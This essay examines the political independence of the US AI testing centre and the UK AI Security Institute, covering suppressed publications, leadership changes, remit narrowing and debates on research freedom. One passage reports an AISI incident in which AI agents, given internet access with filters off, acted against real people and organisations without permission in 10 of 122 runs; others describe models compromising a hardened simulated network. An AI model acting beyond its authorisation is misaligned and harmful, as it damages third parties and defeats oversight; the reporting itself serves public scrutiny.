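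Someone who recently worked for a company has a conflict of interest when testing its products, though recusal or a cooling-off period would normally deal with it. But if the feud was the reason, the White House was choosing its chief tester according to which companies it liked. It had no general objection to industry ties. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* points out that Trump's first two AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were technology investors.

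The replacement, Chris Fall, was well qualified. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had spent more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* A government can therefore control who leads a laboratory without choosing less qualified scientists, and the director's CV would not reveal the problem.

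In May the centre announced that it would test models from Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The announcement then disappeared from the Commerce Department's website without explanation. Anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered its removal because Trump had not yet completed a new executive order on AI. NIST also renamed its AI consortium that month. The change was small, but it was the second time in about a year that the government had imposed a change in the terms of its work with outside partners.

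Trump signed the executive order on 2 June, telling agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. He ruled out compulsory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. The following week the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order.

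The reported motive was national security. Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had pressed for model evaluations to give more weight to security, at a time when Anthropic's Mythos had proved capable of carrying out cyberattacks. Some officials suspected that Cairncross and his allies simply wanted more say over testing. They complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the halt in the statement the newspaper printed. She praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together.

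Fall's resignation became public on 20 July, about three months after he took the job. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes an agency left without permanent leadership at a delicate moment for policy. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, the administration gave no reason for his departure. No public evidence links it to the publication halt. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting head of the centre and still held both posts in November.

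### Reporting to the White House

In August members of Congress began to ask why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, which would bring the centre closer to the offices that had reportedly ordered the halt. The three would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Reuters, whose summary CNA carried, could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

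According to an unnamed senior Commerce official cited by The Information, six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. If so, the minister responsible for the centre had offered to share control at about the time Burns left, and the White House did not seize it from a reluctant department.

The Associated Press described a less formal arrangement on 8 November. Two former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts differ in detail, but they appear to come from different people, including a serving White House official with no obvious reason to invent the plan. The White House therefore probably now supervises the centre's senior staff, though the exact arrangement is uncertain. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

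An informal line of command is difficult to challenge because it may leave no document that a congressional committee can demand. It also does not fit neatly into one of the five channels. An official who receives regular reports from the testers can comment on their plans and drafts, and let them know which results would be unwelcome, without formally deciding anything about money, staff or publication. The Associated Press calls the centre an independent division of the Commerce Department. That independence always rested only on custom, since both the department and the White House could change how the centre worked without a new law.

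The centre's latest name change shows how far the president's preferences reach into its work. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now describes the centre's task as securing the potential of "commercial SI systems". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, so readers of the centre's documents have to work out whether a sentence refers to such a system or to an ordinary chatbot.

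### What stopped and what continued

The centre has released assessments of two Chinese models since the reported halt, so the Associated Press's statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), released on 17 July, about five weeks after the reported halt, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. A joint report with the British institute, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), followed six days later. NIST also lists guidance on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI. The guidance carries the CAISSI name, so the centre must have issued it after the latest renaming.

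The centre's two July assessments were of Chinese models, and used American models mainly for comparison. The centre found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models. For Kimi K3, the testers used 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, and measured how far each model got in turning a flaw into a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to find the limits of their abilities. The public could see from these figures that American models were the most dangerous of those tested, but not which company's model was worst, because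 the American figure was a group average.

The difference may have an innocent explanation. The centre can download open-weight models without permission, whereas American companies hand over their unreleased models voluntarily and might stop if the government published embarrassing results. But a government that promotes its own AI industry also has a reason to publish the weaknesses of Chinese models and keep quiet about American ones, and the published record fits both explanations.

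The British institute's practice suggests that company secrecy is not the only reason. It also depends on voluntary access, yet it still publishes results on named American models. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed a simulated attack on a company network (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Its staff had spent five months building the test, which GPT-6.2 Astra completed in just over five hours. Publishing such a result informs the public how dangerous a model has become without teaching anyone how to attack a network.

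National security can justify withholding the details of an attack, but it is a weak reason to stop publishing assessments altogether. The centre could usually remove the dangerous parts and publish the rest, as it evidently did for Kimi K3. A temporary halt while officials agreed on new rules would also be defensible, which is how the Wall Street Journal's sources described the order in June. That justification weakened as the months passed, and in November the Associated Press found that the centre was still keeping a low profile.

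### The centre's part in decisions

Officials can still use unpublished test results, so the halt might have harmed the government itself very little. But in 2026 the centre seems to have had little influence on the most important decisions about AI models. In June, the Commerce Department's export restrictions cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Transformer reports that the centre appears to have tested the affected technology only days before, and that someone briefed Fall on its abilities. Yet the decision came out of a contest among people the president listens to, including Sacks, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Transformer also writes that the centre was only marginally involved in the decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

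Transformer wants a stronger centre, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that was called Open Philanthropy when it supported RAND. But other reports support Transformer's account. NDTV noticed that the centre was missing from Gold Eagle, a White House programme launched in July to coordinate reports of software flaws, although the Commerce Department took part. However, Fall, the centre's head, held technical meetings with Anthropic and, according to Politico, helped lead the talks about restoring access to its models. He was therefore involved in carrying out the decision, even if his staff's tests did little to shape it.

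Political control cannot explain all of this weakness. The centre has never had the power to make companies or other agencies act on its findings, and it is small. Its money from Congress and half of a two-year loan give it about $15 million for 2026, a fraction of the British institute's budget. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by the American ones. A lack of staff would be enough to explain this difference.

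But the two problems make each other worse. Lutnick lifted the restrictions on Anthropic after nearly three weeks and said the company had dealt with the government's concerns. Without a published assessment, nobody outside the government could check whether the restrictions had matched the danger or whether Anthropic had reduced it. If the centre had published its results, officials could still have ignored them, but they would have had to explain why.

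### The argument for being close to the White House

The administration has a reasonable argument for the move. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where officials make decisions about AI. Events in June support this, because decisions were forming around Wiles, Bessent and Sacks while the testers worked elsewhere. If the centre's scientists sat in the same offices, an official drafting an export control might ask them whether it made sense. Some people who follow the centre also told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could make it more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

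Those on the other side fear that officials would change or play down findings that displeased the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, has a broader objection. He thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, which pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. His objection would hold even if every report reached the president unaltered, because the president's security staff would still decide which risks the centre looked for.

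An AI testing institute can work closely with political leaders and still publish. Jade Leung was the Prime Minister's AI adviser while she was chief technology officer of the British institute, which went on publishing. American officials stopped many of the US centre's reports before moving it closer to the White House, and they have not publicly promised to restore them. More funding would make these changes easier to defend, but in November the Associated Press still gave the centre's annual budget as $10 million. Budgets change slowly, so an increase may still come.

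The centre's future role was also unsettled at the end of 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate AI policy, gave leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, had already asked what government testers were for if companies hired their own evaluators. Members of Congress were considering bills that would put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, and another bill that would make the National Security Agency responsible for testing powerful models.

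### How common interference is in government science

Much of what happened to the centre is known only from anonymous sources. Surveys of other government scientists help readers judge how credible their accounts are. In June 2013 the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, a trade union, invited 15,398 federal scientists to take a survey on interference, and 4,069 replied. The Conservative government of the time had tightened the rules on speaking to journalists. *The Big Chill*, the union's report on the survey, found that 90% of respondents felt they could not speak freely to the media about their work. Thirty-seven per cent said that in the previous five years someone had prevented them from answering questions from the public or the media, and 24% said that someone had asked them to leave out or alter information in a government document for non-scientific reasons.

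The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, asked scientists in US agencies similar questions during George W. Bush's presidency. At the Fish and Wildlife Service in 2005, 20% of 414 respondents said that superiors had directed them to inappropriately exclude or alter technical information. At the Food and Drug Administration in 2006, 18% of 997 said they had been asked to do so for non-scientific reasons. Of almost 1,600 Environmental Protection Agency scientists in a survey published in 2008, 889 reported political interference in the previous five years, though this count includes milder kinds than altering information. In 2018, under Trump, the group contacted more than 63,000 scientists at 16 agencies. Only 4,211 replied, and half of them thought that political considerations made it harder for their agency to base decisions on science.

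These shares are probably too high, because scientists with grievances are more likely to reply and both organisations were campaigning on the subject. About 17% of the Food and Drug Administration's scientists replied, and 26% of the Canadian scientists. If none of the scientists who didn't reply had been asked to alter a document, the true shares would be about 3% at the Food and Drug Administration and 6% in Canada. The true shares lie between these minimums and the published figures, and even the minimums would mean that hundreds of Canadian scientists had received such requests.

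A report of political interference in a government laboratory is therefore plausible enough to take seriously even if its sources are anonymous. But the surveys mostly record pressure on single documents or interviews, in agencies that have thousands of scientists and, in many cases, legal duties that continue whoever is in office. At the American testing centre, one reported order stopped a whole series of publications, and the White House or the centre lost two directors in about three months. The Canadian media rules are a closer parallel because they affected almost everyone at once.

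The Canadian surveys also suggest that the effects can outlast the policy. A new government relaxed the rules after the 2015 election, but when the union repeated its survey in 2017, 53% of scientists still felt unable to speak freely to the media, down from 90%. A similar survey would be difficult to run at CAISSI because the staff is so small that managers could probably guess who gave which answer. The former officials who spoke to the Associated Press withheld their names because they feared repercussions for people still working there.

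## What researchers gain by working inside government: the UK's AI Security Institute

Formally, AISI is almost as exposed to politicians as the American centre. It belongs to a ministry, no act of parliament sets out its duties, and companies give it their models voluntarily. Yet it has kept publishing and grown, and in November 2026 the Prime Minister quoted its directors' warnings to a parliamentary committee. AISI is therefore the best available test of the view that AI risk researchers achieve more inside government than outside it.

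### Money and people

AISI's website gives its size as £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and other published figures are close to these. In October 2026 the AI minister also counted over a hundred technical experts (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies some $80 million, roughly the website's figure. The further £120 million in the autumn Budget is probably spread over several years.

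Zero Energy, a simulated company network, is an example of what this money pays for. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built it with an American security company, SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security, helped review its design. The AI models tested on it began with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain control of its research section. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

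GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of the test cost only $168 and took 15.4 hours, about three times as long as the five-hour run that made the news. A university could afford that, but few could give specialists five months to build such a network and then pay them to build a harder one because the first models to succeed had beaten it so thoroughly.

AISI pays less than the companies do, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has been effective at bringing technical talent into government. Scientists may accept the lower salary partly because a government post offers early access to new models and a chance to influence policy. If so, losing that access would make it harder for AISI to recruit, whatever its budget.

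AISI also funds researchers outside government. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control, with grants of up to £1 million. The recipients keep their university or charity posts, so they benefit from a ministry's money without becoming civil servants. But AISI decides which problems the fund covers, and the fund's partners include Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world have also adopted AISI's evaluation tools, which they can use without giving up any independence.

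### Unreleased models and secret knowledge

AISI's staff look for ways around a new model's safeguards before its release, when the company can still fix flaws easily. Academics who test the model after its release may find the same flaws, but by then criminals can look for them too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment testing.

Government status probably helps the institute get access to models. A company that shares an unreleased model risks leaks and bad publicity, and it may trust a state body with security procedures more than a charity. It also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a government. But these reasons don't give the institute a right of access, and some developers have refused. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the Commons science committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to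 get some models for the testing that was supposed to be central to its work.

Secret information helps researchers choose what to test. If a model correctly answers 20 questions about making a pathogen, whether this matters depends on which steps have stopped past weapons programmes, and much of that knowledge is classified. A researcher without clearance may spend months measuring whether a model helps with an easy step. When Peter Kyle announced the institute's new name in February 2025, he listed the defence ministry's science laboratory, the NCSC and the wider national security community as its partners.

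AISI also passes information to the agencies. When it published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, issued a companion post telling British organisations that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus" for all of them. He also warned them not to treat the test as proof that AI could break into any well-defended organisation. A university laboratory could have published the same result, but it could not have arranged for the national authority to explain it to every hospital and power company at the same time.

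A drawback of this arrangement is that outsiders cannot fully check tests that rely on secret information. They can assess whether AISI's statistics are sound, but not whether it chose the right dangers to test for.

### A direct line to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing use of AI to build better AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day Burnham read their conclusion to the MPs who chair the Commons committees: the directors believed, though they remained highly uncertain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques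 would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and plans to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Few academic papers reach a head of government within a day of completion, let alone shape what he tells parliament. Burnham could act on the warning quickly because it came from officials he already knew and consulted.

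This is good evidence of influence but weaker evidence of independence. The warning was awkward for a government that wants AI to drive growth, but it also supported a diplomatic plan that Burnham was already promoting in September. He chose to release the letter, but a prime minister who disliked a similar one could have withheld it without the public knowing it existed.

### Awkward findings

AISI has a respectable record of publishing embarrassing findings. The Zero Energy results embarrassed AISI itself, because its experts had designed the hardest test they could and the models solved it at the first attempt. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI admitted the speed of progress had caught it off guard and found no evidence that the acceleration would slow. AISI also disclosed that a badly configured router had given the models a better starting position than it intended, which weakens the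 result. An institute concerned only with headlines might have left this out.

AISI faced a harder test of its candour on 28 July 2026, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI had given AI agents (models that can carry out tasks by themselves) a cyber security challenge, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published its *Incident Report*, with a technical report, on 4 August.

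AISI investigated itself, so readers depend on its own account of what went wrong. But it published that account despite strong reasons to keep quiet. The incident undermined its claim to expertise in containing dangerous systems, and ministers were presenting the institute to other countries as a model.

In September AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs in a letter that the institute had not received Anthropic's latest model. This was an unwelcome admission for the government, which was then offering AISI's services to the world.

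These disclosures concerned AI companies and AISI's own failings, and one touched on a diplomatic difficulty. None was a finding that a British ministry was using AI dangerously, so AISI's record does not show how ministers would react to one.

### The change of name

In February 2025, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said the new name better matched priorities the team had always had. He said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". He also announced a criminal misuse team that would work jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and borders.

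Critics saw the change as a real reduction in the remit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's work. Others pointed to the timing. A few days earlier, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and the new administration in Washington was hostile to research on bias. Within weeks, American officials had rewritten the agreements between their own institute and its partners.

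Kyle was only partly right that nothing had changed. The institute's founding paper of 2023 had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the harms it would evaluate, though its best-known work, then and later, dealt with dangerous abilities. Kyle did not confine the renamed institute to crime, since he also included risks that might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute has continued to study some effects on society, and its home page features its large experiments on how AI persuades people, which *Science* published.

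Kyle said that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through its work on testing and assurance and a grant competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The government therefore still worked on bias, but no longer in its largest AI research body. A grant competition has no permanent staff of scientists and does not get unreleased models to test. A researcher would now be less able to find out whether a new model treats benefit claimants differently by ethnicity.

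Kyle may have protected AISI's security work by narrowing its remit to keep it out of arguments about speech. An institute that ruled on whether chatbots were politically fair would soon have been drawn into a party dispute, as the American centre was, and a Conservative or Labour government might then have wanted to close it. But Kyle made the decision alone, without a vote in Parliament, and his successor could narrow the remit again with another written statement.

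### Civil servants and advisers

Working inside a ministry restricts what researchers may say as individuals. Most of AISI's scientists are civil servants, and the Civil Service Code forbids them to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. The Official Secrets Act makes some damaging disclosures a crime. Under government guidance, officials who appear before parliamentary committees do so on behalf of ministers and under their direction.

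On 13 October 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, took evidence on AI safety. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns. AISI appeared on the final panel, beside senior government officials. The former employees had faced contractual and financial pressure to stay quiet, but they could speak for themselves in public. An AISI scientist who thought that a manager had softened a report would have to complain internally or risk dismissal, and the public might never hear of the dispute.

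Senior appointments bring AISI even closer to ministers. According to the Cabinet Office, Jade Leung held two full-time posts at once, as the Prime Minister's adviser and AISI's chief technology officer, until she gave up both at the end of September 2026. As adviser she worked on economic growth as well as security, and Narayan credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones, which are meant to attract data centres and other investment from the industry. She therefore helped lead the testing of AI companies while working on a policy to attract their investment. Her double role may well explain AISI's easy access to the Prime Minister, but it is difficult to see how AISI could have kept that access without the conflict of interest.

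The same small group of people also moves between government and the companies. Matt Clifford, another former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, was chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, when he accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic, intending to keep both posts. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest and asked the government what assessment it had made beforehand. Clifford then resigned from ARIA. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote to the government to ask whether it would review its rules on moves between senior policy posts and technology companies. The case did not involve AISI, but AISI recruits from the same group.

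### The promised law and the department

The government once planned to put more formal distance between itself and AISI. In November 2024 Kyle said that legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. That would have given it a board and a separate legal existence. The law had not been passed by November 2026, when the business committee reported that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI and that AISI's work relied on voluntary cooperation.

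Because no statute establishes AISI, it also moves with its department, and since July 2026 it has been hard to tell which department that is. That month the government reorganised several ministries, creating a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Beyond the Vote (2026) lists a letter in which Byrne asked the business secretary to explain the implications. Narayan, the minister for AI, holds his post jointly in the new department and the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister. On 30 November AISI's website still described the institute as part of the science department, DSIT.

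The website is probably out of date, since the minister responsible for AISI no longer sits in DSIT, but it is unclear whether AISI now formally belongs to the new department or the Cabinet Office. This affects who approves its budget and which MPs question it. Byrne had to ask for his department's remit and budget after the change, because a British prime minister can reorganise departments without passing a law.

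### The dispute over American models

AISI's dependence on voluntary access became a diplomatic problem in September 2026. Mythos 5.1 was the model that de Zoete had told MPs was missing. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, Anthropic said this was because only a set of American organisations had it. Politico then reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had made the White House request for OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until a US review. Sean Cairncross, who heads that office, was among the officials who had reportedly told the American centre to stop publishing in June.

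An unnamed senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to protect American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. That is a sensible precaution if a model can find ways to break into computers, because a partner government might otherwise learn of weaknesses in American systems before the US does. But the policy may not have been as settled as the official claimed. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September, so either American agencies had already finished with it or the policy was newer than the official implied. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the affair as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

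British officials played down the effect and stressed that the two governments were working closely together, Business Standard reported. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's December results show that it had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by then. It is not publicly known whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

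Narayan attributed the restored access to conversations with the American government and acknowledged that it might not last. The Indian Express quotes him as advising countries that rely on other people's technology to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Those conversations are one of the better arguments for keeping AISI inside government. A charity or university that lost access to a model could complain to the company and perhaps to a newspaper, whereas AISI could ask for help from a prime minister who was meeting President Trump that same week. But AISI's official status may also have helped cause the problem, because the White House was controlling what it shared with a foreign government. A private tester might have attracted less attention, though it would have had less chance of reaching a settlement.

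A British law requiring companies to hand over models would only partly help. The business committee wants one, and Britain could probably make access a condition of selling a model there. However, most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and if Washington forbade an American company to comply, the company would most likely obey its own government. It could then delay the model's British release, leaving AISI with nothing to test.

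### Who should decide how much risk to accept

Ministers have a principled reason to keep researchers close. In AISI's July incident, careful measurement showed that agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Whether that is too high depends on what society gains from such agents, who would suffer if they went wrong, and how to weigh one harm against another. Scientists have no special authority on those questions, and voters can remove a minister who answers them badly but not the head of a research institute.

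Burnham argued in his November statement that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, also concluded that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to parliament and informed by research. In his October speech, Narayan recalled that Britain's early laws on child labour in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it appointed four factory inspectors in 1833. He argued that the state needs its own experts, or elected politicians will make decisions they cannot understand or carry out.

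Much of this is persuasive, but it is a much stronger argument for letting ministers control decisions than for letting them control evidence. Suppose a government allows a model onto the market although its own scientists found that the model could disable a hospital's computers. Voters can hold ministers responsible for that choice only if they know about the finding. A minister who can keep it secret escapes the accountability that justified giving ministers the decision. The committee seems to have recognised this. According to a summary by SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, it held that companies and citizens, as well as MPs, should be able to find out who sets the limits, what evidence they rely on and how to challenge them.

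The harder issue is who chooses the research questions. A decision to study biological weapons and not discrimination in welfare systems is partly a judgement about whose harm matters, although researchers like to describe it as a scientific matter. On that view, Kyle was entitled to set AISI's priorities. But it does not follow that he should have been able to set priorities for every publicly funded researcher, because voters also need to learn about risks that ministers prefer not to look for.

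Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable and AISI would supply technical evidence. A new statutory regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the rules. It could require independent checks of companies' safety claims, pause dangerous training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session. It also wants safeguards to apply during a model's development, and firms to reassess the model when its abilities or safeguards change substantially.

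Keeping AISI out of enforcement may encourage companies to speak more freely to its scientists, who cannot fine them, and means the scientists do not have to defend earlier regulatory decisions when new evidence appears. But if AISI's findings could trigger a ban, a developer that expected AISI to pass its results to the regulator would have nearly as much reason to be guarded with AISI as with the regulator. The committee's proposed powers of access would then matter more than companies' goodwill.

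The plan also leaves AISI's position largely unchanged. The report lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal access to models, compulsory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The list omits who appoints AISI's director, how a minister may change its remit, and whether it may publish a finding against ministers' wishes. These omissions are serious if ministers are to base decisions on AISI's evidence, because the quality of those decisions would depend on a body that ministers could still redirect with a written statement.

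Accountability to parliament has not run smoothly either. On 7 September, Byrne (2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*) complained to AISI's director that the institute had taken almost two months to reply to his committee's July request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. The delay may have had an innocent cause, since AISI had been dealing with its own incident and a reorganisation of departments. It gave evidence five weeks later. Still, AISI is accountable to the public through ministers, so it should reply to MPs promptly.

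The government normally has two months to reply to a committee's report, so its reply to *Guardrails for growth* was due in mid-January 2027. Narayan had said in October that ministers would legislate "wherever necessary". In his November statement, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's independent evaluations. His office also listed independent checks on developers among the aims of the international agreement. These aims are close to the committee's, but companies could still refuse at that point.

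### Rules or goodwill

AISI and the American centre started within weeks of each other. Both are small scientific teams inside a government department, and neither had its own statute when it began. Both depend on companies for models, and both had an early leader from the head of government's office. AISI has kept its publications but the American centre lost many of its own, so the formal rules explain little of the difference.

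Some rules help. British law requires civil servants to be recruited on merit, and a new minister cannot replace an institute's staff with supporters. But those rules protect the employees' jobs but not the institute's programme, and they would not have stopped a minister from ordering AISI to keep its Zero Energy results secret on security grounds.

National interest explains more of the government's willingness to let AISI publish unwelcome findings. Apart from Google DeepMind, whose parent company is American, Britain has no leading AI developer, so a damaging report on a new model rarely hurts a British company. In the United States, it would hurt a major domestic industry. Successive governments have also presented AISI as proof that Britain matters in AI, and it would undermine that claim if a director resigned over a suppressed report. AISI's budget has helped too, since it pays for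 enough staff to make the institute useful to companies and other countries.

AISI survived a change of governing party in 2024 and a new prime minister in July 2026. That is evidence of stability, and informal customs can last a long time when everyone benefits from them. But each of those governments wanted an AI institute with an international reputation, and as far as outsiders can tell, none had to choose between AISI's candour and something it wanted more.

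The G20 presidency could force that choice in 2027. As part of his diplomacy, Burnham has asked AISI to propose international standards and offered its expertise to other countries. The Straits Times reports that he wants leaders to reach an agreement at their summit in November 2027. If AISI finds a serious flaw in an American or Chinese model a few weeks before the summit, his negotiators may ask it to wait. De Zoete could refuse, but he would have no law to cite in support of his refusal.

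## Whether freedom and long-term funding produce better research

A government could promise never to suppress a finding and still choose every research topic itself. People have long disagreed about whether this would make research worse. Most still take positions that come from two scientists who worked in Britain, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal and the chemist Michael Polanyi.

### Bernal and Polanyi

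Bernal, a communist, wanted research planned for public purposes, and he thought the Soviet Union was already doing this. His essay *The Social Function of Science* (Bernal, 1938) argued that starvation, disease and war continued only because political and economic systems were out of date, and that science would become a helpless tool of other forces if scientists ignored its social purpose. He expanded the essay into a book, which opens by recalling that the First World War and the economic crisis had led some people to demand an end to research (Tyabji, 1999, *Science or society?*). Western governments rejected his communism but adopted much of his approach to planning. *In Retrospect* (Pielke, 2014) notes the irony that in 2011 Tom Coburn, a conservative Republican senator, called for research planned around social objectives, much as Bernal had.

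According to Fehér's *Science and Liberalism*, Polanyi visited the Soviet Union in 1935 and disliked what he saw of state control over science. In his best-known reply to the planners, *The Republic of Science* (1962), Polanyi imagines a team that has to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. If the organisers share out the pieces and each helper works alone, hardly any of one person's pieces will fit together. If every helper gets a full copy of the puzzle, the team will be little faster than its best member. The helpers do much better if they work in sight of each other, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. A supervisor who directed every move would reduce the team to what one mind could manage. Polanyi thought that scientists coordinate in the same way, by responding to each other's published results.

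Polanyi also thought nobody could foresee which research would turn out to be useful. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC panel for technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Soon after the war, the Royal Society's committees drew up lists of neglected subjects to guide British universities. Polanyi served on the chemistry committee, found its list vague and trivial, and reported that the exercise had almost no effect. He concluded that a government "can kill or mutilate the advance of science" but cannot shape it.

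The argument has weak points. Fehér observes that the jigsaw shows at most that a central director is unnecessary, and that Polanyi needed other analogies, such as the growth of a living organism, to argue that direction does harm. The jigsaw analogy also makes a large assumption, that science has a single solution whose pieces are bound to fit. The example of the bomb supports Bernal as well as Polanyi, because the theory came from free inquiry but the weapon came from a tightly directed project. *Science Policy and Its Myths* quotes the American physicist Harvey Brooks, who held that governments plan science even when they refuse to, largely as a by-product of other decisions.

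Bernal and Polanyi were closer on how scientists work than their politics suggest. Bernal wrote that scientists act on advice rather than orders. The two disagreed mainly about whether society should set the purpose of research. The Spectator (1949), discussing a book of Bernal's essays, described the balance between planning and freedom as a question of degree that depended on the subject and the scientist's temperament. *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science* (Hartl, 2012) reaches a similar view, taking Polanyi's warnings seriously but moderating his conclusions.

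### Spreading the bet on AI risk

Polanyi's argument does not cover all AI risk research. He set aside the work of industrial and government laboratories, and Fehér explains that Polanyi saw no harm in directing applied science, since its tasks come from outside anyway. A team that has three weeks to find out whether a new model can break into a network is doing applied work, so by Polanyi's account its managers may tell it what to test.

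His argument has more force on the larger problem of controlling systems much more capable than today's. AISI's directors have warned that current techniques may not be enough for such systems, and researchers disagree about what might work instead. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists about research priorities, in categories that include mathematical proof that a system is safe, better training methods, techniques for supervising AI systems, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Each depends on a different guess. Proofs, for example, will help only if someone can state precisely what safe behaviour is, and interpretability only if people can learn to read a model's inner workings.

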